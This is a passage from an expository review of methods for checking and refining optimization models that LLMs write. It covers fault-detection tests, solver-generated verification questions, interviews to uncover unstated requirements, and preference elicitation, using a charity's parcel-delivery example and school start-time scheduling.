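| Reversing "at most" or "at least" | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Writing a limit's value permanently into the code | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| Dropping a term from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Deleting a constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
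| Exchanging two limits | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Writing a coefficient permanently into the code | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% |
| Using one number at ten times its value | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Exchanging two activities' coefficients in a constraint | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% |
| Doubling the whole objective | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Adding a redundant constraint | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| None (the correct models) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

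The 5% rule finds more faults of most types, but it also flags 54.9% of correct models. It flags models with a doubled objective or a redundant constraint at the same rate, so its flags don't help distinguish those models from correct ones. It does better with deleted constraints, flagging 86.8% of the models that have one. The rule could still help a reviewer willing to look through many false alarms, but an automatic repair system that relied on it would often change correct models.

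The perfect score for swapping "maximize" and "minimize" is also less impressive than it looks, because one of the checks compares the model's direction with the direction stated in the description. For most other errors, detection depended heavily on whether a suitable test applied. Across five types of error that need special conditions, the tests found 70.0% of the mutants where the conditions held and 23.5% where they didn't.

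The tests also flagged 40.4% of the mutants that kept the correct optimal value. A full set of tests took only about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per model on these small problems.

### Faults that such tests cannot detect

Suppose the LLM's code halves the village time, perhaps because the LLM misread the 2 hours as covering two trips. The hours limit becomes t + (2 ÷ 2)v ≤ 100. The solver returns 100 parcels in total, for example 80 town parcels and 20 village parcels, which would actually take 120 hours.

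No sound test that changes only one number can detect this fault. The faulty model always gives the total that a correct model would give for half the village time in the data. If the time rises, the total still moves in the right direction. If the time becomes a million hours, the model still rules out village parcels, because half a million hours is also too long. When a test changes some other number, such as the hours or the demand in town, the faulty model responds like a correct model of a charity whose village trips take 1 hour. Such a charity could exist and its model would pass, so the faulty model passes too.

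Swapping the data of the two activities does expose the error. Town parcels now take 2 hours each and village parcels take 1, but the code halves the village time. The limit becomes 2t + ½v ≤ 100, with at most 40 town parcels and 80 village parcels. In the model, 80 village parcels take 40 hours, and the remaining 60 hours allow 30 town parcels. The total rises from 100 to 110 parcels, but it should stay the same because the swap only exchanges the activities' names.

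As Li and Hai's proofs predicted, such swaps accounted for almost all the detections in their experiment when a model used a number at ten times its value. Most of these errors still went undetected because many problems have no comparable pair of activities.

The swap works here because the code treats villages differently from town. If the LLM had copied the village time into the data as 1, both activities would take 1 hour, the total would stay at 100 after the swap, and the test would miss the error. Checking that every number in the data also appears in the description would miss it too, because the description contains a 1.

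The tests also can't detect a constraint that never affects the solution. Suppose the LLM invents a rule that the charity may deliver no more than 500 parcels a week. If no test calls for more than 500, the model behaves like one without the rule. The invented limit does no harm today, but it would if the charity grew. Tests with larger numbers can reveal it, but they would still miss any limit above the largest number tried.

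Doubling the whole objective is also undetectable, but it is harmless because the recommended plan would be the same. Only the reported total would change, from 90 to 180.

### Testing without the known structure

When Li and Hai tested without using the known structure of the correct model, overall detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, while the false alarm rate stayed at zero. Detection fell because the tester needs that structure to decide how a model should respond. For example, to require that a model become infeasible at zero hours, the tester has to know that it should include an hours limit. The tester can't learn this from a model whose hours limit has been deleted, so detection of deleted constraints fell to zero.

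The higher figure therefore doesn't fully support the claim that no reference is needed. Li and Hai took the structure from experts' formulations of the problems, which a user such as the charity's manager wouldn't have. The 29.2% figure is a better guide to what the tests can do in practice, though it still depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose.

An LLM can omit the same requirements from its written formulas and its code, in which case comparing the two doesn't reveal the omission either. Zhang and colleagues found an example in which the LLM had to choose tour packages at the lowest cost while meeting two minimum standards of quality. It left both standards out of the formulas and the code. The resulting plan offered no tours and cost nothing, whereas the correct minimum cost was 16,300.

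Li and Hai's own system has a simple check for some omissions. An LLM first lists the numbers in the description and their roles, then writes the model using references to that list. The system rejects any model that leaves out a listed number, apart from shares and percentages, which it handles separately. This would catch the charity's missing hours limit before any test ran, because the model would not use the 100.

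The tests can miss the absence of a rule that has no number of its own. In the bakery problem, a depot can ship only if the company opens it. When Li and Hai deleted this rule for one depot, the calculated cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, a saving the company could never achieve, and the tests did not detect the deletion.

Relying on an LLM to label the roles brings back false alarms. The tests flagged 155 models that had the right value, but 119 of them were faithful to the description. The most common cause was a wrong label, such as treating the time per item as a limit. The proofs were valid but started from false statements about the roles.

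Li and Hai reduced this problem by skipping a test whenever the model used a number in a place that didn't fit the number's label. The tests then flagged 13 models with the right value, down from 155. But they also caught only 15.9% of the models with the wrong value, down from 27.6%, because mislabelled roles and real errors can look alike.

### Having the solver write simpler questions

*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) combines the solver with an LLM's reading of the description. Judging whether a whole model is right is hard for an LLM, so the system, VeriSimpl, uses the solver to produce many easier questions, each about a specific plan with specific numbers. The LLM answers them from the description without seeing the model, and VeriSimpl compares those answers with what the model implies.

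To check a constraint, the solver looks for three plans that satisfy all the other constraints. One satisfies the constraint being checked with room to spare, one meets it exactly, and one violates it. The LLM then decides whether the description allows each plan.

In an example about storing and selling timber, the code divided the storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, so it allowed a stock of only 20. The solver produced a plan with a stock of 21 as an example of what the model forbids. An LLM that reads the description can easily see that 21 is acceptable, and the disagreement counts against the model.

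VeriSimpl checks the objective and how the parts fit together by first having the solver find the model's optimal plan. It then shows the LLM all the values except one and asks it to work out the missing one. In the timber example, the faulty code charged the same storage cost several times. Given all the purchases, sales and stock levels, the LLM only had to calculate the profit, and it got a different figure from the code. VeriSimpl also tries hiding all the values at once, so the LLM must solve the entire problem.

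VeriSimpl has an LLM write up to ten models for each problem and picks the one with the most agreement. With GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, this raised the average share of correct answers on four benchmarks from 56.6% for a single attempt to 65.5%. A simpler method, in which the LLM corrects its code using error messages, reached 59.1%. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a single attempt averaged 62.5%, VeriSimpl 72.8% and the simpler method 67.9%.

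For a user, the more interesting result may be what happens when a model passes every check. Abdul Rahman and colleagues measured precision, the share of these models that gave the right answer, and coverage, the share of all right answers that came from such models:

| LLM | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.5% | 23.0% |

With GPT-4o, a model that passed every check was right about nine times out of ten, but about two-thirds of the right models failed at least one check. A manager could examine the passing models less closely but would still have to examine most of the correct ones. With DeepSeek-R1, the benefit was small, since 72.8% of the chosen models were right anyway. These figures are averages over four benchmarks, one of which had only 17 problems, so a few cases can change them noticeably. On both measures, a model counts as right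 if its answer matches the label, which a faulty model can do by accident.

The high precision with GPT-4o depended on combining the checks. With only the questions about constraints, precision was 75.7% and coverage was 78.9%. Requiring more agreement rejects more faulty models, but it also gives the LLM more chances to make a mistake about a correct one.

Unlike Li and Hai's tests, VeriSimpl doesn't produce proofs, because a disagreement may be the LLM's mistake. Agreement can also mislead. In one shift-scheduling problem, the model and the LLM's answers both misinterpreted what "start time" meant, so a wrong model passed. (Whether LLMs can be trusted as reviewers more generally is a separate question.)

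Abdul Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions don't cover parts of the description that the model omits entirely. The questions may still reveal an omission by chance. In the charity's model without the hours limit, the solver might test the limit on town parcels with a plan for 79 town parcels and 40 village parcels, and the LLM could detect that this takes 159 hours. But VeriSimpl creates its questions from the model's constraints, so none of them is specifically about the hours.

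### The description as the standard

The main objection to all these tests is that they measure the model against the description. The charity's original model passes every sound test. Its total falls when village trips take longer, as it should, but that doesn't show how long the trips take in January. The manager's wish for at least 20 village parcels is unwritten, so the tests have no number to change and no role to check.

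## Asking what was left unsaid before the model is written

No one will learn that the manager wants at least 20 village parcels unless someone asks. People who favor asking before the model is written think that the most serious mismatches come from what the decision-maker never said, and that it is too late to start checking once the model is finished.

For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimization models in fields from agriculture to defence. Clients' first descriptions were often vague and sometimes contradictory, and the necessary knowledge was spread among different people. The modellers filled the gaps over weeks of meetings, emails and site visits. One said clients respond best to specific questions.

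*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026), an LLM tool for business users, imitates such a consultant. It interviews the user before it starts modelling, asking at most one question per turn. It then summarizes the objective, decisions, constraints and data for the user to correct. The charity's manager could easily spot a wrong number in this summary, but a missing village minimum would be harder to notice.

### How much people leave out

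Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how often people forget to mention objectives that matter to them. They asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a decision, then showed them a master list of about 30 possible objectives, such as a school's location or its choice of electives. The students ticked the ones that mattered to them and marked which of these matched something on their own list. A ticked objective without a match counted as omitted.

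| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked | Already written down | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA programme (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues summarize this as "nearly half" omitted, though the averages are slightly above half in all three studies.

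The omitted objectives were often important. In the first study, 10% of the students had not written down the objective they then ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. These students ranked their objectives right after seeing what they had missed, which might have biased them, so in the second study the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking. In that study, 35% had missed their most important objective. Among each person's top ten, omitted objectives had an average rank of 5.8, compared with 5.1 for the others.

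Students in the first two studies had already chosen their programme. In the third, students were still looking for an internship, and they had a week to think, a reminder, and encouragement to consult other people. They still omitted more than half of their objectives. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the omitted objectives at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had written down. To catch careless answers, the researchers also included an objective that no student had mentioned, and it scored only 2.9.

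Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to amend. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14 (36%). The executives agreed as a group that the full list captured what the company wanted. Some may have cared little about some items, so the average executive probably forgot fewer than the 25 objectives he or she didn't name.

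These results are good evidence that people leave out much of what matters to them, but weaker evidence that the omissions are the most harmful mistakes. An omitted aim does no harm if the recommended plan happens to satisfy it, and Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

### Helping people to remember

Two years later, the same researchers looked for remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). They first asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. About half said their thinking had been too narrow, and over a third said too shallow. The earlier data also pointed to narrow thinking. In the first MBA study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best-covered category, where an even spread would have given 1.84. In their worst-covered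 category, they listed 0.58 instead of 1.36.

Category names might therefore help. In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then got a second chance to add to their lists, this time with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". On average, they added 4.5 objectives to their original 7.25. But it wasn't clear whether the headings or the second chance had helped.

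In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had only one chance to list their objectives. Some saw category names, some saw four sample objectives, and some saw neither. Those who saw category names wrote longer lists but missed as many objectives from the master list as those who saw neither, 7.9 on average. Those who saw the samples missed 10.8 on average. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, and the researchers suspect that samples fix people's attention on what they have just read.

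In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to extend the list. Five of the requests included a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their important objectives at first.

| Request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
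| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 |

The warning made the biggest difference, and adding category names to it produced no statistically reliable gain. The students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones, so they weren't just padding their lists.

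A chatbot that ends an interview with "Is there anything else?" is asking roughly the same thing as the first request in the table, and 80% of the students added nothing in response to that request. The chatbot would probably do better to tell the manager that most people forget about half of what matters to them, and to ask for a few more points.

### Lists written by LLMs

An LLM could also supply a master list. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from 2024, to list objectives for six decisions. Decision analysts had already published carefully built sets of objectives for all six. Simon and Siebert rated the LLM's lists from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the ratings.

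Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the lists were poor as a whole. The median rating was 6.25 for understandability and 2.75 for completeness. For evacuating large buildings, the LLM wrote 20 objectives but left out the risk to rescuers.

Many of the items the LLM listed were means objectives, which matter only because they serve another goal. For automated driving, it listed short response times, which matter because they make driving safer. An objective function that rewarded both short response times and safety would count safety twice. Telling the LLM to leave out means objectives barely helped.

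Keeney reviewed the two lists for building evacuation and judged them "better than most individuals could create", though unfit for a serious analysis. His judgment is compatible with the low ratings, since unaided people do so badly. But Simon and Siebert compared the LLM with experts and did not have ordinary decision-makers write lists for the same problems. They advise people to write their own list before looking at the LLM's, so that it doesn't anchor them. The 2010 experiment supports that advice, because sample objectives did harm there.

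People may also feel less attached to aims that an LLM has worded for them. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 470 people reflected on their past year. Some then wrote three personal goals themselves, while others received goals that an LLM had written from their reflections. The LLM's goals were more specific and measurable, but two weeks later 46.6% of the people who received them had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8% of those who wrote their own. A charity's delivery targets are less personal, so the effect may be smaller for them.

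### When a description is complete enough

An interviewer needs to know when to stop asking questions. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, call a description formulation-complete if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same model structure, meaning the same kinds of variables, constraints and objective. Let P be the description together with the conversation so far, B(P) the set of plausible ways to fill the gaps, and φ(P, c) the structure that results from one such way, c. Then P is formulation-complete if the set {φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P)} has exactly one member.

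The charity's description fails this test. The villages may or may not be entitled to a minimum. Both readings are plausible, but only the first adds the constraint v ≥ 20. Drivers may also be able to work paid overtime, in which case the model needs a variable for the extra hours and a cost for them in the objective.

By contrast, suppose the manager had forgotten to say how long a village trip takes. Every plausible answer would give the same structure with a different number, so this gap alone would not make the description formulation-incomplete, even though no solver could solve the model without that number. The definition also doesn't cover numbers that are present but wrong, such as the two hours that become three in winter.

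The definition also depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". Anyone can think of another rule the manager might want, such as an equal workload for every driver. If every such rule counted, hardly any description would be complete.

### Testing whether LLMs ask

Ge and colleagues avoid that difficulty in their benchmark, OR-Clarify, by removing known facts from complete descriptions. They leave the setting and the numbers visible and withhold about half of the eligible facts about the objective, constraints and assumptions. If the rest of the description already implies a fact, they don't withhold it. The benchmark has 100 cases with 178 withheld facts. They count 158 of these as core because missing them could make the model materially wrong.

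An LLM then questions a simulated user for up to 20 turns. The simulated user is another LLM that knows the withheld facts but answers only what it is asked. A third LLM judges the conversation afterwards. The questioner gets credit for a fact only if it raises that specific point before it declares itself ready to model, so catch-all questions don't count. The questions are open in one version, while in the other each has three suggested answers and usually a fourth option, D, for a correction in the user's own words.

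Ge and colleagues tested four LLMs without special help. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, recovering all the core facts in 58.3% of runs in both versions. The others did so in 43.4% to 50.6% of runs. The models typically asked two to four questions.

InterOPT, the researchers' own system, splits the work into two stages, which it repeats at every turn:

1. An LLM searches the description and the conversation for gaps that could change the model, and adds up to three to a running list. It looks in six areas: objectives, the scope of the decision, operating rules, time limits, relationships between the parts, and whether each limit is strict or flexible.
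2. The LLM decides whether to ask or stop. If it asks, it drafts three questions, each about a gap on the list if any are still open, and chooses one.

For the charity, the first stage might record that the description doesn't specify whether the villages have a guaranteed minimum. The second would turn that into a question for the manager. The six areas resemble Bond and colleagues' category names, but they prompt the questioner instead of the person answering.

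These are the results with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the questioner:

| Version | Method | All core facts recovered | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | LLM alone | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| Multiple choice | With a second LLM reviewing the decision to stop | 51.7% | 2.9 | 0.61 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| Open | LLM alone | 47.2% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
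| Open | With a second LLM reviewing the decision to stop | 49.4% | 5.6 | 0.42 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| Open | Interview method adapted from ORPilot | 58.3% | 4.9 | 0.27 |

InterOPT did best in the multiple-choice version, but it asked about four times as many questions as the LLM did on its own. Part of its advantage came from these extra questions, since it kept finding facts after the other methods had levelled off. The running list also helped, as the success rate fell to 56.4% without it. With open questions, InterOPT did worse than the simpler interview adapted from ORPilot.

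### Silent assumptions

The last column of the table counts silent assumptions. An LLM makes one when it treats an answer as settled although the user has never confirmed it. For example, it makes one if it writes in its summary that the charity's drivers can't work overtime without having asked, but not if it lists overtime as an open question. Even InterOPT made about one silent assumption every three runs. These assumptions are dangerous because they can end up in the specification, and the model will then be checked against them as if the manager had stated them.

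OR-Clarify leaves all the numbers visible, but LLMs also guess numbers. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) built a system that compares the numbers in the LLM's code with those in the description, asks the user about any the LLM made up, and corrects the code. They tested it on 1,723 problems from which they had removed important numbers. When the LLM kept its guesses, between 5.6% and 34.2% of its answers were right, depending on the collection of problems. When the system asked questions, an average of 1.4 to 5.7 per problem, between 27.0% and 87.6% of the answers were right.

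The simulated user in this test always revealed the exact number, which real managers often can't do. Sadeghi and colleagues also tried asking the most important questions first, using the solver to estimate how much each number affected the result. This made no clear difference. The average over the seven collections was 66.4% with the ranking and 66.1% without it. The system also can't repair a model whose structure is wrong. If the LLM leaves out the village minimum, for example, the code contains no guessed number to ask about.

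### Knowing when to stop

With open questions, InterOPT declared itself ready in nearly every run, but the judge found that it had stopped too early in 203 of 500 runs (40.6%). One reason is that the LLM may stop while its running list still has open gaps. The list also marks a gap as "asked" once the LLM has asked about it, even if the answer didn't resolve it.

Forcing the LLM to work through the whole list would not be enough, because finishing it would not show that the LLM had found every unspoken requirement, and there is no fixed number of them to find. Sadeghi and colleagues' system has an easier task because a program contains a limited set of numbers, so the system can stop once it has settled every guessed one.

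Asking more questions can also make people answer less carefully, which these experiments don't capture. A simulated user answers the tenth question as carefully as the first, while a busy manager may start to agree with whatever the chatbot suggests. Ge and colleagues count the questions but can't say how many a real person would put up with.

### Answers steered by the question

Suggested answers make a question easier to answer, but the right answer may not be among them. None of the three suggestions fitted for 132 of the 1,129 multiple-choice questions that the researchers checked (12%), and each time the simulated user chose option D and gave a correction. Without option D, the simulated user had to pick the closest suggestion, and the LLM recovered all the core facts in 44.7% of runs, compared with 50.6% when D was available.

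A real manager might not. Suppose the chatbot asks whether the charity wants to deliver the most parcels, reach the most households or drive the fewest hours. A manager who cares about all of these, and about the villages too, could pick the first and never mention the villages. The simulated user has a fixed set of facts to compare with the options, so its aims can't shift to fit them. (How far simulated users resemble people in general is a separate question.)

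A conversation can change what people care about while they are deciding. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Sadek and Desai, 2026), adults gave advice on dilemmas. Some discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with the fixed text, the conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards their own interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, although the conversations weren't meant to persuade anyone. There was no sign that people's advice became more alike, so it's unclear how much such a shift would alter an actual decision, but a manager's answers may partly reflect the interview.

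### Aims the person does not yet know about

OR-Clarify tests whether an LLM can obtain facts that the user already knows. The students in Bond and colleagues' study were in a harder position, since they couldn't recall many of their objectives but recognized them on a list. A specific question can also prompt recognition, if the questioner thinks to ask it. The charity's manager might not mention the village minimum when asked about "other requirements", but would probably remember it if asked whether any area must receive a certain number of parcels.

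It also helps to ask more people. The drivers know that village trips take three hours in winter, so asking them could correct a false assumption that the manager shares with the LLM.

Finding more aims doesn't determine which ones belong in the model. Bond and colleagues give the example of a decision with 30 objectives, perhaps five of which would enter the formal comparison of alternatives. The manager would still have to say which aims are strict requirements, which can be traded off, and which matter only as a means to something else.

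Even a specific question can fail, because a manager who has never seen a plan with only 10 village parcels may say in good faith that the villages need no minimum.

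## Showing solutions and revising the model after each reaction

Boston once used an optimization model to draw up new school start times, but the attempt failed. Its designers wanted to save money and improve equity, judging by the headline of a 2020 Kellogg Insight article listed in the researcher Arthur Delarue's *Media Coverage*.

Explanations of the failure differ. Drossman and colleagues write that people felt excluded from the process. If that was the problem, the same schedule might have survived had people helped to make it. The headline of a Boston Globe report, "Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer," suggests that people disliked the schedule itself, which would mean the model probably lacked something they cared about. Both explanations may be true, but Sébastien Martin, one of the people who give the first, has a stake in it because he also helped design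 the more participatory process that San Francisco used.

Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026), in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describe that process. Lian calls the difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma because policymakers understand the objectives and constraints but can't solve the problem, while researchers have the algorithms but don't know the policy context. The team built interactive spreadsheets that let principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators explore schedules, see the trade-offs between aims, and find out what was feasible. The system helped San Francisco's school district shift start times across all 133 of its schools in 2021, according to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Two cities are too few to show that the tools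 were the reason San Francisco carried out its plan.

Drawing San Francisco's school zones raises a similar problem. People usually have to state their preferences before they have seen a feasible map, according to *Optimization Meets Participation*, a project that generates such maps with the people concerned. The constraints they want often can't all be met at once, so the project shows them which ones they could relax.

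### One round of the loop

These projects reflect the view that people recognize a bad plan more readily than they can describe a good one. A concrete plan can provoke an objection that no interviewer thought to ask about. The procedure is a loop:

1. The solver produces a plan, and the LLM or a human modeller shows it to the decision-maker.
2. The decision-maker says what is wrong with it.
3. The LLM or modeller turns the objection into a change to the model, usually a new constraint or a new weight in the objective function.
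4. The solver runs again, and the loop repeats until the decision-maker accepts a plan.

The charity's first plan has 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels, 90 in all. The manager sees it and objects that the villages should get at least 20. The LLM adds the constraint v ≥ 20. The solver returns 60 town parcels and 20 village parcels, 80 in all, and the manager prefers this plan.

A real manager might only say that the villages are getting too little. The LLM would then have to ask for a number or guess one. If it guessed 15, the plan would have 70 town parcels and 15 village parcels, 85 in all. The manager might object again or accept the plan because it is better than the last one.

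The LLM could also give village parcels a higher weight, w, so that the solver maximizes t + wv, but this would not produce the plan the manager wants. A village parcel takes as long as two town parcels, so with any w from 1 to just under 2, the solver still returns 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels. With any w above 2, it fills the villages first and returns 20 town parcels and 40 village parcels, a total of only 60. At exactly 2, these two plans tie with every plan between them that uses all 100 hours, and the solver may return any of them. The LLM should respond to this objection with a constraint rather than a weight, but it can't tell which to use from the manager's words.

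Modellers worked this way before LLMs. O'Brien, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative location modeling of hand sanitizer deployment based upon qualitative interviews*, modelled where Clemson University should put sanitizer dispensers during the pandemic. They first considered modelling how students moved between buildings, until the facilities staff pointed out that every dispenser had to be indoors. Their first version divided the dispensers among buildings according to how often people used the outside doors. It didn't specify where in a building to put them, but later versions chose individual doors. They made five versions in all, with interviews and meetings along the way.

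### Learning the weights from comparisons

A verbal objection to a solution shows which way to change the model but often not how far. Formal preference elicitation estimates how far by asking the person to make a series of simple choices between two options. It assumes that the person has a utility function, a rule that scores each possible decision by how much the person values it. The method fixes the function's form in advance and infers its weights from the choices.

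Suppose the manager's utility is t + wv, with w unknown. The manager would rather deliver 10 more village parcels than 15 more town parcels, so 10w is more than 15 and w is above 1.5. The manager would also rather deliver 30 more town parcels than 10 more village parcels, so 10w is less than 30, which narrows w to between 1.5 and 3.

When several weights are unknown, the possible combinations form a many-sided shape, and each answer cuts off part of it. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) explain in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* that each question in the classic version of this method is meant to cut the shape roughly in half.

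Cutting the shape in half is not always the most useful thing to do, because what matters is which plan to recommend. Another approach looks at how much the person could lose from a wrong recommendation, which researchers call regret. For the charity, measured in town parcels, the losses are:

| Recommended plan | Loss if w is 1.5 | Loss if w is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 town, 10 village | 0 | 30 |
| 40 town, 30 village | 10 | 10 |
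| 20 town, 40 village | 15 | 0 |

For example, if w is 3, the first plan is worth 80 + 3 × 10 = 110 and the last is worth 20 + 3 × 40 = 140, so recommending the first loses 30. The middle plan has the smallest worst-case loss of all feasible plans. The manager next compares it with a plan that could beat it by the largest margin, such as 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels. If the manager prefers the middle plan, w is above 2 and the best plan has 40 village parcels; otherwise, w is below 2 and the best plan has 10. Asking instead whether w is above 2.5 could leave the choice open.

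People sometimes answer wrongly, and a method that trusts every answer may then rule out the true weights for good. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, instead keep a probability for each possible set of weights. An answer makes some weights more likely and others less likely, but excludes none. They also replace the worst loss with an expected one. If x is the recommended plan, y a rival plan, f_w(x) the utility of x under the weights w, and p(w) the probability density of those weights, the expected regret is:

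∫ max{0, f_w(y) − f_w(x)} p(w) dw

If w is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3, the charity's middle plan has an expected regret of 5 against the plan with 40 village parcels, because it scores no worse than that plan when w is 1.5 and 10 points lower when w is 3. For each plan, the method finds the rival against which the plan's expected regret is highest. It recommends the plan whose highest expected regret is lowest, and the next question for the person is a comparison of that plan with its rival.

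Bourdache and colleagues tested this on 50 random problems with five objectives and 100 items to choose from, using simulated people who gave the wrong answer 24% of the time. A method that trusted every answer reached at most 90% of the best possible utility in three-quarters of the cases. From the sixth question on, their method reached at least 95% in three-quarters of the cases. But each simulated person cared about only one of the five objectives, which is simpler than what most managers want.

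Other problems take many more questions. The method in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) needed 20 comparisons to get within 10% of the best solution on average when planning routes with 10 stops. It needed 50 when choosing the components of a computer. Few managers would answer 50 questions about one delivery plan, but the charity could reuse the learned weights every week.

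Defresne and colleagues sorted possible routes into groups and took the two routes in each question from different groups. Without this step, 98.3% of the pairs were too alike to be informative, and the method satisfied only 40% of the simulated users rather than all of them.

### When the preferences have a different form

These methods can fail if they assume the wrong form of utility function. The manager wants to deliver at least 20 village parcels and, after that, as many parcels as possible, so t + wv is the wrong form.

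The manager chooses a plan with 60 town and 20 village parcels over one with 80 town and 10 village parcels, which implies that w is above 2. The manager also chooses the 60-and-20 plan over one with 20 town and 40 village parcels, which implies that w is below 2. Both choices are honest and fit the real aim, but no value of w fits both.

If a method treated every answer as correct, no weights would fit them all, which would at least reveal that something was wrong. A method that allows for mistakes would treat one of the honest answers as an error and continue. It might still recommend the right plan as a compromise, but it would have learned the wrong aim and could recommend the wrong plan in a week with different hours.

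Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues (2021), in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, found milder consequences of a wrong assumption about preferences. Shortly before the search ends, their method shows the person a wide range of predicted trade-offs and uses the one they pick to aim the last steps. The method assumes that people judge a solution mainly by its worst weighted objective. The researchers then simulated people who added up the weighted objectives instead. On three test problems, asking them still led to better solutions than not asking, although the benefit seemed slightly smaller than when the assumption was right.

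This method may tolerate wrong assumptions about preferences because a person who picks from the whole range of solutions shows directly which region they like. The test was also easy, since the assumed and true preferences involved the same two objectives, and leaving an objective out of the model is a more serious error.

### A test with simulated conversations

Drossman and colleagues tested free conversation, in which the person can say anything. They used a small version of San Francisco's problem, with 10 schools, 5,857 students and three possible start times. This gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible schedules. LLMs played the decision-makers, and each had a hidden utility function:

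U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

The weights add up to 1. The first term, f₁, is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on when one particular school starts. The second is 1 if the largest number of students starting at the same time, which stands in for the cost of buses, stays below a limit, and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 if the average change from current start times stays below a limit, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers wrote 109 such functions with different best schedules. They combined each with two ways of speaking, vague or precise, and two kinds of feedback. Some simulated people learned from a tool only whether a schedule was the best possible for them, while others also learned the schedule's utility and the goals it met. This made 436 simulated decision-makers. Each talked to eight versions of the AI modeller, for a total of 3,488 conversations, which cost $800. A conversation's score was the utility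 of the best schedule found, divided by the highest utility possible for that person.

One conversation shows how the loop can find an aim that the person's requests conceal. A simulated parent at the Ortega preschool began by asking for an earlier start. In the parent's hidden function, the earliest start was worth 0.252, an average change of at most 11.5 minutes was worth 0.416, and a peak of at most 2,500 students was worth 0.332. These were the main schedules the parent saw:

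| Schedule | Ortega starts | Average change (minutes) | Peak number of students | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting proposal | 9:30 | 8.5 | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| Ortega as early as possible | 7:50 | 19.5 | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| Ortega in the middle slot | 8:40 | 11.5 | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| More changes allowed at other schools | 8:40 | 14.5 | 2,560 | 0.126 |
| Both district figures kept low | 9:30 | 11.5 | 2,453 | 0.748 |

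The last schedule was the best possible for this parent, even though Ortega starts at 9:30, the time the parent originally objected to. The only change from the starting proposal is that two large high schools, Balboa and Galileo, swap start times. An LLM that took the opening request literally would have stopped at the schedule with the 7:50 start.

In the main comparison, the AI modeller had a description of the problem and four ready-made tools for fixing or forbidding a school's start time, changing the weights, limiting an objective, and removing a constraint. GPT-4.1 played both the modeller and the decision-maker.

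| | Average score | Best schedule found |
|---|---|---|
| Starting proposal | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One message and one reply | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| One message and one reply, with the person told to share everything | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

Instructions to share everything helped precise speakers most. They got the best schedule in 33.5% of single exchanges, compared with 19.3% for vague speakers. In full conversations, the rates were 73.4% and 56.9%.

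Conversation does better partly because it allows more attempts. Each conversation is scored on the best schedule that came up at any point, and the simulated person can test each schedule with the tool. The results are still strong evidence against relying on a single description, since even people who knew their own utility function and tried to share all of it usually failed to get their best schedule in one attempt.

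### How much the design of the AI modeller matters

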